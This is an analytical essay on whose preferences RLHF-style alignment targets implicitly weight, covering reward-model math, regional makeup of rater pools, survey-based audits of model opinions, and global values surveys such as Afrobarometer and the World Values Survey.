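# Whose preferences an AI alignment target should weight as the world's population shifts

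## What a preference-based alignment target is and where its weights come from

An alignment target is whatever developers train an AI system to conform to. It can be a list of rules or a moral theory, but for chatbots it is very often a summary of what people say they prefer. Because those people live in particular places, the target gives some populations more influence than others. The weighting problem is deciding how much influence each population should have. This would be hard even if the world's population were fixed, but it is shifting. The United Nations expects most future growth in sub-Saharan Africa, which supplies little of the feedback used to build these targets.

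Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to get a divorce, and the chatbot knows nothing about the person. It can treat divorce as a private decision and give practical advice, or it can treat the marriage as something to save if possible. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in India called divorce morally unacceptable in 2025, compared with 55% in Nigeria, 30% in Kenya, 5% in Germany and 4% in Sweden. An answer that assumes there is nothing wrong with divorce therefore conflicts with the views of most adults in India but few in Sweden.

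Religion raises the same difficulty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Compromise is sometimes possible. When the researchers offered 15,000 people in five countries a choice of replies reflecting different values, preferences centred roughly on the balanced reply. But in every country a substantial share leaned clearly one way or the other, so a model with a single default answer will disappoint some of them.

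### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it tends to reproduce whatever its sources contain, including abuse. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters (also called annotators or labellers) see several responses to the same prompt and mark which is best. Second, where several raters judged the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses these records to fit a reward model, which assigns a numerical score to any response. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

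The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If responses a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. To fit the scores, the developer looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If 80 of 100 comparisons favour a, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

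The formula has no term for who the rater is. A hundred people who would each pick option a four times in five leave the same record as eighty people who would always pick it and twenty who never would. Individual indecision and disagreement between people therefore produce the same number, even when the disagreement is between continents. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, so it has the same limitation.

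Public preferences can also enter through written documents. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and compares answers against a short list of principles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the preferences then trace back to whatever does the labelling. The public therefore has a say only if it helps to write the list. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes to it came from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs".

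### Weights that nobody chose

Fitting a reward model means minimising a loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of −log P(chosen over rejected). Each comparison enters the sum once. Sort the N comparisons by the raters' region, write n_g for the number from region g, and divide by N:

average loss = sum over g of (n_g / N) × (average loss on region g's comparisons)

The fraction n_g / N is the region's implicit weight, the influence it has on the target because of its share of the data. A developer who counts every comparison equally sets a weight for every region, even without intending to, and any region without raters gets a weight of zero. Equal counting is the standard method, but there are others, such as the lottery-based reweighting in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

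The mix of nationalities in a rater pool can change which reply scores higher. In a hypothetical pool of 80 Germans and 20 Indians, each rater compares a reply that disapproves of divorce with one that does not. If they choose as Pew's respondents answered, 5% of the Germans and 65% of the Indians pick the disapproving reply, so it wins 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 65% = 17% of the comparisons. With 20 Germans and 80 Indians, it wins 53% and becomes the higher-scoring reply, although neither group's views have changed.

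Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a more general result. A model fitted to pooled, anonymous comparisons has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks one rater for each question and answers as that rater would. A rater's chance of being picked equals their share of the labels on that question. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Neither assumption will hold exactly for a commercial chatbot, so the lottery is best treated as an idealised picture of how the weights act. In that idealised picture, RLHF has always set people's weights, in the researchers' words, "implicitly through who enters the labeling pool".

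Real systems may be more lopsided than the lottery. In the German-heavy pool, a lottery would still produce the disapproving reply about one time in six, but a model trained to always give the top-scoring answer would never produce it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, warn that a single reward model for all annotators inadvertently favours dominant groups. Outsiders will seldom be able to check for this, because nobody can compute n_g / N without a count of raters by region. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about the process.

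A developer might reply that it never hired its raters to represent anyone. Coyne allows for this by separating three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a plain fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to settle the matter because they are a representative sample of the people it affects. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment, the raters don't need to be representative, and the designers can overrule any rater they think is mistaken.

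That position is coherent, but it gives the company's staff the only say on divorce. Anyone who finds that hard to accept for a contested family question is relying on one of the other two roles, in which raters either report a population's views or speak for it, and both require a pool that resembles the population. Coyne advises splitting the rating work into separate dimensions and picking a role for each, which seems right because checking whether a response contains working code is a different job from judging whether it gives good marital advice.

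### Decisions that come before the process

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that someone who finds the implicit weights indefensible cannot avoid choosing weights by asking humanity what it wants, or by letting a sufficiently clever AI work it out. Any AI designed to act on the aggregate ethical views of society requires three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation).

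The choice of who has standing, meaning whose preferences count, has a large effect on the result. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, so excluding children, as elections do, can change the result on subjects where they disagree with adults. Excluding "very bad people" requires defining who they are, which is difficult. The decision about people not yet born could matter even more, since they could vastly outnumber the living.

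The way preferences are measured also affects the target. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the studies used different procedures. The method can also matter for a single person. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy, and either behavior could be defended as reflecting her real view.

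Preference data also have a measurement problem because raters can only choose among the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four candidate replies in the ordinary way, the set included one leaning towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If a rater would have preferred such a reply but never saw one, giving her comparison more weight does not recover that preference.

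Preferences can be aggregated by "one person, one vote" or by a rule like that of the United States Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population, and the results differ greatly. Baum's cautionary case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it. This weighted users by how many messages they sent, and the most active ones taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Standard RLHF has a milder version of this problem, since a rater who judges 500 pairs has fifty times the influence of one who judges ten.

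Delegating these decisions is circular. To ask the world how to weight its regions, someone must first choose whom to ask, how to ask them, and how to count the replies. Baum compares this to deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote, and cites women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes much the same point about technical methods. An AI might learn values by imitating a moral expert or by inferring them from large records of behaviour, but someone still has to decide which expert or whose behaviour to use, and how to make that choice.

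The electorate in the suffrage example depended on its starting membership, but it also enlarged itself. So Baum's argument allows for a process that revises its own rules over time, although it rules out a neutral first round. How much the first round matters will depend on how easily later rounds can undo it.

Baum draws a stronger conclusion, that the case for building AI on society's aggregate views is weak because doing so at most reduces the extent to which designers impose their own. That reduction may still matter a good deal. A developer who decides that every adult counts once openly imposes one contestable view, which people can argue with, instead of having to impose a separate view on divorce and every other subject.

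### Which behaviour has to be shared

The choice of weights would matter much less if each user could have a different model. Gârbacea (2026) argues for something close to this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like blunt replies and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be blunt and serve the 40% worse, while personalisation could serve both groups.

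This is convincing for much behaviour. Under Gârbacea's test, behaviour can vary between users only if its effects stay with the user. Tone, length, format and level of expertise pass easily, since one user's terse replies make no difference to another. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties must be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics can be personalised with safeguards. For example, a user who has explained her faith and asked for advice on divorce in light of it can reasonably have it.

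The user at the start of this discussion had explained nothing, however, and got the default. OpenAI describes defaults as the model's "best guess" behaviour when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference. People can override them, but OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that they will not work for all users and contexts. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English replies matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. Some of the models shifted towards more traditional replies in Hindi, which suggests giving each country or language its own default. That would help, but the weighting problem would remain within each group, because a default for India would still have to serve both the 65% who think divorce is wrong and the rest who do not.

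Refusals are shared more strictly. OpenAI's hard rules, mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risk, direct physical harm or lawbreaking, are ones that no user or developer can switch off. Milder limits work in the same way. *Personalisation within bounds*, a policy framework from 2023, suggests that *Personalisation within bounds* (2023)

 could mean letting models express different political views, but only within the limits of liberal democratic values. People disagree about those limits, and a limit that each user sets alone is no limit. Gârbacea would establish the bounds through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", which is sensible, and which brings back Baum's questions of who takes part and how to count them.

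Personalisation helps least with agents, meaning AI systems that act in the world on someone's behalf. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. One study found that energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how the developer programs the vehicle. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, even though other people live with the pollution. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such people indirect stakeholders, and mentions patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes.

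When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it added guidance on personalisation and changed its guidance on how models should control and communicate side effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Owners and bystanders will disagree about how much inconvenience or risk an agent may impose on bystanders to save its owner an hour, and people in different regions probably will too. An agent can suit all its owners and still behave in a way that most of the people it affects would reject.

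## Measuring whose preferences current models reflect

Replacing implicit weights with chosen ones first requires finding out what the implicit weights are. One way is to count the people who supplied the feedback. Another is to ask the finished model survey questions and see which country's people give similar answers. The two methods can give different results because feedback is only one influence on a model and raters often follow instructions that somebody else wrote.

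### Who supplied the feedback

The representation ratio is a group's share of the preference data divided by its share of the population the target should serve. A group with a ratio of 1 has influence in proportion to its size, and a group with a lower ratio has less. Suppose a hypothetical pool has 1,000 raters who each judge the same number of pairs, and 20 of them live in Africa. Africa supplies 2% of the data but has about 19% of the world's people, so its ratio is 2/19, or about 0.1. The rest of the world supplies 98% of the data and has 81% of the people, so its ratio is about 1.2. Per head, people outside Africa have more than eleven times the influence of people in Africa. A group's ratio also falls if its share of the population grows while the developer keeps hiring the same mix of raters. If Africa's share rose to 25%, its ratio would drop to 0.08.

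Calculating the ratio for a dataset requires knowing where its raters live, and PRISM is one of the few that records this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Participants described themselves in a survey, then each held about six conversations with a selection of 21 language models and scored the replies. An ID links each score to the participant's profile. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers wanted samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, which took at least 300 people in each country. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. So two countries with about 5% of the world's population supply around 40% of the participants, a ratio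 of about 8. The researchers acknowledge that their sample skews White, Western and educated.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform and collected 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so the data include disagreements between people. But the annotators come from only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Those five countries hold about a quarter of humanity, and everyone else, including all of Africa, has a ratio of zero. The dataset is still a big improvement on HH, Anthropic's earlier and widely used dataset. HH contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people who made nearly 1,500 each on average, and it does not show which person made each comparison.

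OpenAI consulted the public for a different purpose, to revise its Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts. They came from 19 countries, including Kenya, South Africa and India, but all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, again about 8 times its share of the world's population. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

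That figure is limited evidence of broad agreement with the Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the reasoning model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The disagreements also clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where countries are likely to differ. And because the sample included only people who read English, it cannot show whether the Spec suits people who don't.

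The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, has tried to sample the whole world. In its *Global Dialogues*, people spend 15 to 60 minutes online discussing questions about AI. The first pilot reached 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, according to the project's *2024 Annual Report*. Prolific, which recruits the participants, sets quotas by regional population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people gets 8.5% of the places. Where people are hard to reach, places go to anyone in the region, first come, first served, so a few well-connected countries could fill the region's quota.

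Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked how well seven rounds of the survey matched the world's population. For each group i, their index compares the sample share p_i with the population share q_i:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum over groups of |p_i − q_i|)

A score of 1 means the sample perfectly matches the population. Global Dialogues averaged 0.83 by continent, 0.60 by country, and 0.34 by country, gender and age combined. Even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 people could reach only about 0.79 on the combined measure, because there are so many small groups to fill.

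On their scale, any score above 0.8 is "excellent", but the invented pool with 20 African raters would score 0.83 by continent if the other 980 were spread over the other continents in proportion to population. The index subtracts one share from the other, while the ratio divides them, so a sample can have a good overall score even when one continent has a tenth of the raters its population warrants. Anyone using the index should therefore also check the ratio for each region.

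Hadfield and Konya do recommend a second number, the effective sample size, which falls sharply when a group is nearly missing. To make the invented pool representative, an analyst could count each African rater 9.5 times, but the result would then depend heavily on 20 people. The usual formula puts the loss at

effective size = 1,000 / (0.19²/0.02 + 0.81²/0.98) ≈ 400

The corrected pool is about as informative as a balanced pool of 400. For Global Dialogues, correcting by country, gender and age reduces an average of 1,075 respondents to an effective sample size of 189, and no correction can account for a group with nobody in the sample.

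Outsiders can't do any of these calculations for commercial models, because companies seldom publish how many comparisons came from each country, how they screened their raters, or what they told them to prefer. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, did describe its raters, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most human-written preference datasets since then have not included this information. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets that researchers can analyse typically contain a prompt, the candidate replies and a label for the preferred one.

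The raters are sometimes AI models. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied most closely. In those cases, the ratio has to be worked out for whoever gave the feedback that shaped GPT-4.

### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

This secrecy doesn't prevent audits of the finished model, which require only access to it. Many such audits use GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 survey questions that researchers at Anthropic assembled in 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 2,203 of the questions come from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about morals, politics and religion. One of the questions, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, asks whether men make better business executives than women. Each country's figures come from roughly 1,000 to 1,200 respondents.

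The researcher shows the model a question with lettered options and reads off the probability it gives to each letter. If it gives A a probability of 0.6, the researcher treats that like a population in which 60% chose A. The usual way to compare this with a country's real answers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the model's distribution, Q the country's, and M the average of the two, then

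JSD = ½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over the answer options. JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common, so studies report 1 − JSD as the similarity.

One World Values Survey question asks people to choose between freedom and security. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. If those are the only two answers, a model that always chooses freedom has a similarity of 0.83 to the United States and 0.24 to Jordan. Averaging these scores over many questions gives the model's agreement with each country.

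### What the audits have found

Ryan and colleagues used this method to measure how the later stages of training change a model's opinions. They compared nine small open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, at different stages of training, on the 245 questions that people had answered in all seven countries studied: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. Before the later training, Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but Llama 2 Chat, the finished assistant, was 3.5 points closer to the United States. The United States' lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and its lead over China from 1.4 to 3.1, while its position relative to Germany and Australia hardly changed. The other models showed similar trends.

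The study can't establish that American raters pulled the models towards American opinions. The researchers compared models that other people had trained, and most of those had learned from GPT-4's labels. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the preference data from that of the example answers the model learned from first. The starting measurements are also doubtful, because a model that handles multiple choice badly may spread its probability almost evenly over the letters, and it will then look closest to whichever country is most evenly divided. This could explain some of the early closeness to Nigeria. The models are also from 2023, so the result is best treated as historical.

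Jian and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether models can imitate people from each country equally well. They told nine open models to answer as a person of a given country plus two other traits, such as gender and age. They covered 2,420 such groups in 59 countries, using 160 World Values Survey questions, and scored each answer by its similarity to the real group's. They then averaged the scores by country and computed

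equality index = standard deviation of country scores / mean of country scores

A lower index means the model imitates different countries more evenly. A uniformly bad model would also get a low index, so the researchers also report mean accuracy. Mean accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739, and the index ranged from 0.0286 for ChatGLM3-6B to 0.0546 for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models in the test. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, had an index of 0.0486, so its accuracy for a typical country differed from its average of 0.739 by about 0.036.

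That spread is small, but accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, it also rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. When GLM-4-9B imitated Iraqis, its answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis on more than half of the questions. It predicted that around 40% of people in both countries would say they trust their family completely, but the real figures are over 95% in Iraq and about 60% in the United States.

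Missing information explains some of this. When the researchers gave GLM-4-9B the same group's answers to three related questions, its index fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. When they trained five models on human or AI preference labels, however, most versions became no more accurate or equal. All nine original models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers will be out of date. Imitating Iraqis well is also different from giving answers that Iraqis would like.

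The most direct evidence on newer models comes from the advice they give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and a woman's career after her wedding, in prompts covering users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and these scores were compared with World Values Survey answers converted to the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models' picture of the country is outdated.

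The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because they compare an AI judge's score for a piece of advice with a population's answer to a survey question, and the two scales may not match. For example, the study scores advice on the arranged-marriage dilemma against people's views on divorce. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. The ranking of countries is more believable, and it puts Nigeria, the only sub-Saharan country in the study, furthest from the advice its people would get. But Nigeria was also the only non-Western country for which the study used English alone, so language may explain some of its difference from India.

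Models may also resemble a type of person more than any nation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents into five value profiles and found that current models were closest to the rarest. That profile covers 10.5% of respondents and combines a strong interest in power with high self-direction. Giving more weight to an underrepresented country would not necessarily correct this kind of bias.

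### Where these measurements can mislead

A similarity score depends partly on how a model uses the answer options. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had models vote on 5,555 contested United Nations resolutions. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, and its votes most resembled those of Timor-Leste, followed by the Seychelles and Cabo Verde. Those countries also vote yes most of the time, which was enough to put them at the top, so the ranking doesn't show that GPT-5 has Timorese values.

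Survey questions have the same problem when a model gives one answer every time. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) asked GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, to answer five Pew questions as 256 different Americans. On three of the five, 97% to 100% of the simulated Americans gave the same answer. A model like that will match any divided population badly, and will look most like the country where the largest share of people give the model's answer.

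The wording of the request matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for thirteen combinations of country and language, including Kenya and India. They either told the model that the user came from the country, asked it to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say. They took the model's answers to a plain question in English as the baseline and measured how much closer each version came to the country's real answers. For GPT-5.4, stating the user's country closed about 2% of the distance, and asking for a prediction closed about 21%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three versions closed about 6%.

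GPT-5.4 can predict a Kenyan's opinions considerably better than it adjusts to a Kenyan user. Only its ability to adjust bears on whose preferences it serves, so an audit based on its predictions will make it look more representative than its users would find it.

Changing the prompt's language can reverse a result. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B in English to answer the freedom-or-security question as a Jordanian, it put all its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79%, which raised its similarity to Jordan from 0.24 to 0.98. The effect of language also varies by model. Jeripity Venkata found that, with the user's country stated in both cases, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more so. An English-only audit can therefore be wrong about how a model treats people who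 use it in Arabic or Hindi, in a direction that is hard to predict.

Even an accurate measurement of the feedback may not show whose preferences the model reflects. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling by having it score every country as the answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking American adults gave Gallup in 2017. But Starling itself barely reflected that ranking and stayed close to the opinions of the model it was built from, probably because preference training included no questions about favourite countries. If so, the representation ratio is informative only about subjects the training prompts covered, and on other subjects a model keeps the leanings of the text it first learned from, whoever the raters were.

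Ratings may not even record preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping unreliable raters seems sensible, but it also changes how much weight each region implicitly gets if raters in some regions fail the consistency check more often, perhaps because they are working in a second language.

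The most serious weakness of the representation ratio is that it measures where raters live but not whose judgment they apply. In a passage that Coyne quotes, the InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the labelling instructions, settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Ziems and colleagues describe this as common in data work, where a project manager or client often decides which values take priority.

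If the invented pool had 190 African raters, Africa's ratio would rise to 1. But if the instructions told everyone to prefer replies that treat divorce as a private decision, the new raters would mark those replies as better regardless of their own views, and the target would barely change. PRISM avoided this by giving participants no guidelines about what makes a good reply, but a company that pays for labels usually wants its guidelines followed. On any subject those guidelines cover, an auditor would learn more from reading them than from counting raters by country.

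## Using values surveys for regions the feedback data miss

Meta's Community Alignment data contain no judgments from people in Africa, so reweighting the data cannot add African preferences to a target built on them. For decades, though, survey organisations have asked people in countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan about God, government, marriage and their neighbours. Respondents don't judge chatbot replies, but the samples are designed to represent whole populations, and for many countries these surveys are the closest available substitute for such judgments.

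### Four surveys and whom they reach

The World Values Survey has the most questions about morality. Its latest questionnaire has over 200 items on subjects including religion, family, gender, trust in institutions and support for different kinds of government (Alexander, 2022, *Tracking the Pulse of the People*). National teams interview a representative sample of adults, usually in person, about once every five years. The seventh wave closed in April 2024, after India's answers arrived, and the eighth should finish by the end of 2028.

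Afrobarometer, a network of African research organisations, asks about democracy, government, the economy and society. In each country it interviews 1,200 or 2,400 citizens of voting age, face to face and in the language they choose. According to Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting*, researchers divide the country by province and by urban or rural location, then pick small areas at random, giving more populous areas a higher chance. Interviewers choose households at random within each area and alternate between interviewing men and women.

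The Gallup World Poll reaches the most countries, but it mostly asks about living conditions, such as food, work and health, and about confidence in national institutions. Gallup typically interviews 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country. In 2025 the poll included questions about risk for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, whose *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories.

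Pew's global surveys cover fewer countries and focus on international politics, although in some years they include questions on religion and morality, such as the one on divorce. For its spring 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 45,658 adults in 37 countries.

Twelve countries in Africa and the Indian subcontinent have more than 50 million people. The table shows which of them each survey covered in its latest completed wave, with UN population estimates for 2025.

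| Country | Population (millions) | World Values Survey, wave 7 | Afrobarometer, round 10 | Gallup, 2025 | Pew, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 2023 | outside its area | yes | yes |
| Pakistan | 255 | 2018 | outside its area | yes | yes |
| Nigeria | 238 | 2017–18 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bangladesh | 176 | 2018 | outside its area | yes | yes |
| Ethiopia | 135 | 2020 | no | in part | no |
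| Egypt | 118 | 2018 | no | yes | no |
| DR Congo | 113 | no | no | in part | no |
| Tanzania | 71 | no | yes | yes | no |
| South Africa | 65 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Kenya | 58 | 2021 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sudan | 52 | no | no | no | no |
| Uganda | 51 | no | yes | yes | no |

The World Values Survey has the best questions but the weakest coverage of sub-Saharan Africa, the fastest-growing region. Only four of the 66 countries and territories in its seventh wave are there (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe). South Africa has already completed its survey for the eighth wave. The four large African countries that Afrobarometer missed have about 420 million people, more than a quarter of the continent's population. Afrobarometer (2026) expects its next round, which began in July 2026, to cover up to 40 countries with almost 80% of Africa's people.

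A survey can also cover a country without giving everyone there a chance to take part. For safety reasons, Gallup's Ethiopian sample left out Amhara and parts of other regions, about 30% of the population, and its Congolese sample left out areas with 19% of the population. When Gallup scales the Ethiopian sample up to the whole country, people in calmer regions stand in for people living under a state of emergency. This could greatly affect the results on questions about security or trust in the army.

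People in the regions the feedback data miss are generally willing to take part in surveys, so a developer who wants African opinions can get them by paying for interviewers. Gallup's median response rate in 2025 was 72% in Eastern Africa, 70% in Central and Western Africa and 65% in Southern Asia, compared with 3% in Northern and Western Europe.

### Two kinds of survey weight

The first kind of weight corrects a sample within one country. Suppose an interviewer picks one adult at random from each household visited. Someone who lives alone is certain to be picked, while someone in a household of five adults has a one in five chance, so the analyst counts the second person five times as much. The analyst then adjusts the sample to match the census on age, sex and, where the data allow, education. This kind of weight is fairly uncontroversial because there is a right answer to aim for, which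 is the result of surveying every adult in the country.

The second kind combines countries into one average. If p_c is the share of people in country c who hold an opinion, then

average = sum over countries of W_c × p_c

and someone has to choose the W_c, which add up to 1. Equal-country weighting gives each of C countries a weight of 1/C. Per-capita weighting gives each country its share of the total population. Afrobarometer's published averages use the first rule and Gallup's global figures use the second. An analyst who does neither, and simply pools all the interviews, weights countries by sample size. In the World Values Survey's eighth wave, that would give South Africa, with 4,000 interviews, about three times the influence of a typical country.

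Weighting countries by population instead of equally can change a survey's average, as it does for a question reported in *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026). Afrobarometer's interviewers asked people whether they should be able to join any organisation, whether or not the government approves, or whether the government should be able to ban organisations that go against its policies. With 38 countries weighted equally, an average of 64% chose the freedom to join. But only 41% did in Nigeria and 29% in Tanzania, compared with 88% in Mauritius and 86% in Lesotho. Weighting the results by population lowers the average to about 56%, mainly because Nigeria's weight rises from under 3% to 25%.

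The difference can be much larger when India is included. Across the five countries whose views on divorce were discussed earlier (India, Nigeria, Kenya, Germany and Sweden), the average share of people calling divorce morally unacceptable is 32% if the countries count equally and about 60% if they are weighted by population. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average country and the second describes the average person.

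Per-capita weighting makes the world average depend heavily on the quality of a few large surveys. Gallup's Chinese respondents are volunteers from online panels, not a random sample. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so any bias in who joins those panels gets about a sixth of the weight in the world average. If countries were weighted equally, it would get less than a hundredth.

### How far values differ between and within countries

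The best-known summary of the World Values Survey is a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Inglehart and Welzel found the two scales that best separate people's answers to many questions, so the map summarises the values people report, not the values they ought to have. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner, and most of the African countries surveyed are towards the opposite corner.

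Countries on the map differ widely on some questions. In Pew's 2019 survey, now seven years old, 93% of adults in Nigeria, 95% in Kenya and 79% in India said that belief in God is necessary to be moral, compared with 9% in Sweden. In the same survey, 94% of Swedes said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 54% of South Africans, 37% of Indians, 14% of Kenyans and 7% of Nigerians.

However, a country can be more traditional than another on one subject and less so on a different one. Kenyans were more religious than Indians and less accepting of homosexuality, but in 2025 only 30% of Kenyans called divorce morally unacceptable, compared with 65% of Indians. The figure in Nigeria was 55%, so Kenya's answers do not predict Nigeria's either. A developer who knew only that Kenya is a "traditional" society would guess wrongly about the advice Kenyans want on a failing marriage. The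 map can show that a rater pool comes entirely from one corner, but setting weights for a particular subject requires survey answers about that subject.

Africans strongly support democratic procedures but have much less confidence in the people who run them. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (2026) reports that 74% of people across 38 countries want to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections, but only 38% trust their country's election authority somewhat or a lot. Afrobarometer's *Africans support free movement, but remain divided on immigration* (2026) reports that 77% of Africans would like having immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours, or would not mind.

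Averages also hide disagreement within countries. If a share p of a country holds an opinion, two people picked at random from that country will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For the question about joining organisations, this is 41% for an average African country in the survey, and only 46% for two people from different countries. A developer can therefore infer very little from nationality about what a given African thinks on this subject.

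On divorce, however, Swedes and Indians differ greatly, although Indians are also divided among themselves. Two Swedes will disagree about whether divorce is morally unacceptable only 8% of the time and two Indians 46% of the time, but a Swede and an Indian will disagree 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues had people choose between chatbot replies written to represent the ends of the Inglehart–Welzel scales. In every country studied, including India, a substantial share of participants fell clearly into each of the four quadrants of the Inglehart–Welzel map. A developer who represents India in the target only by its average position would therefore misrepresent many Indians. It is better to use the whole distribution of answers, which the values surveys provide.

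### What African publics think of AI

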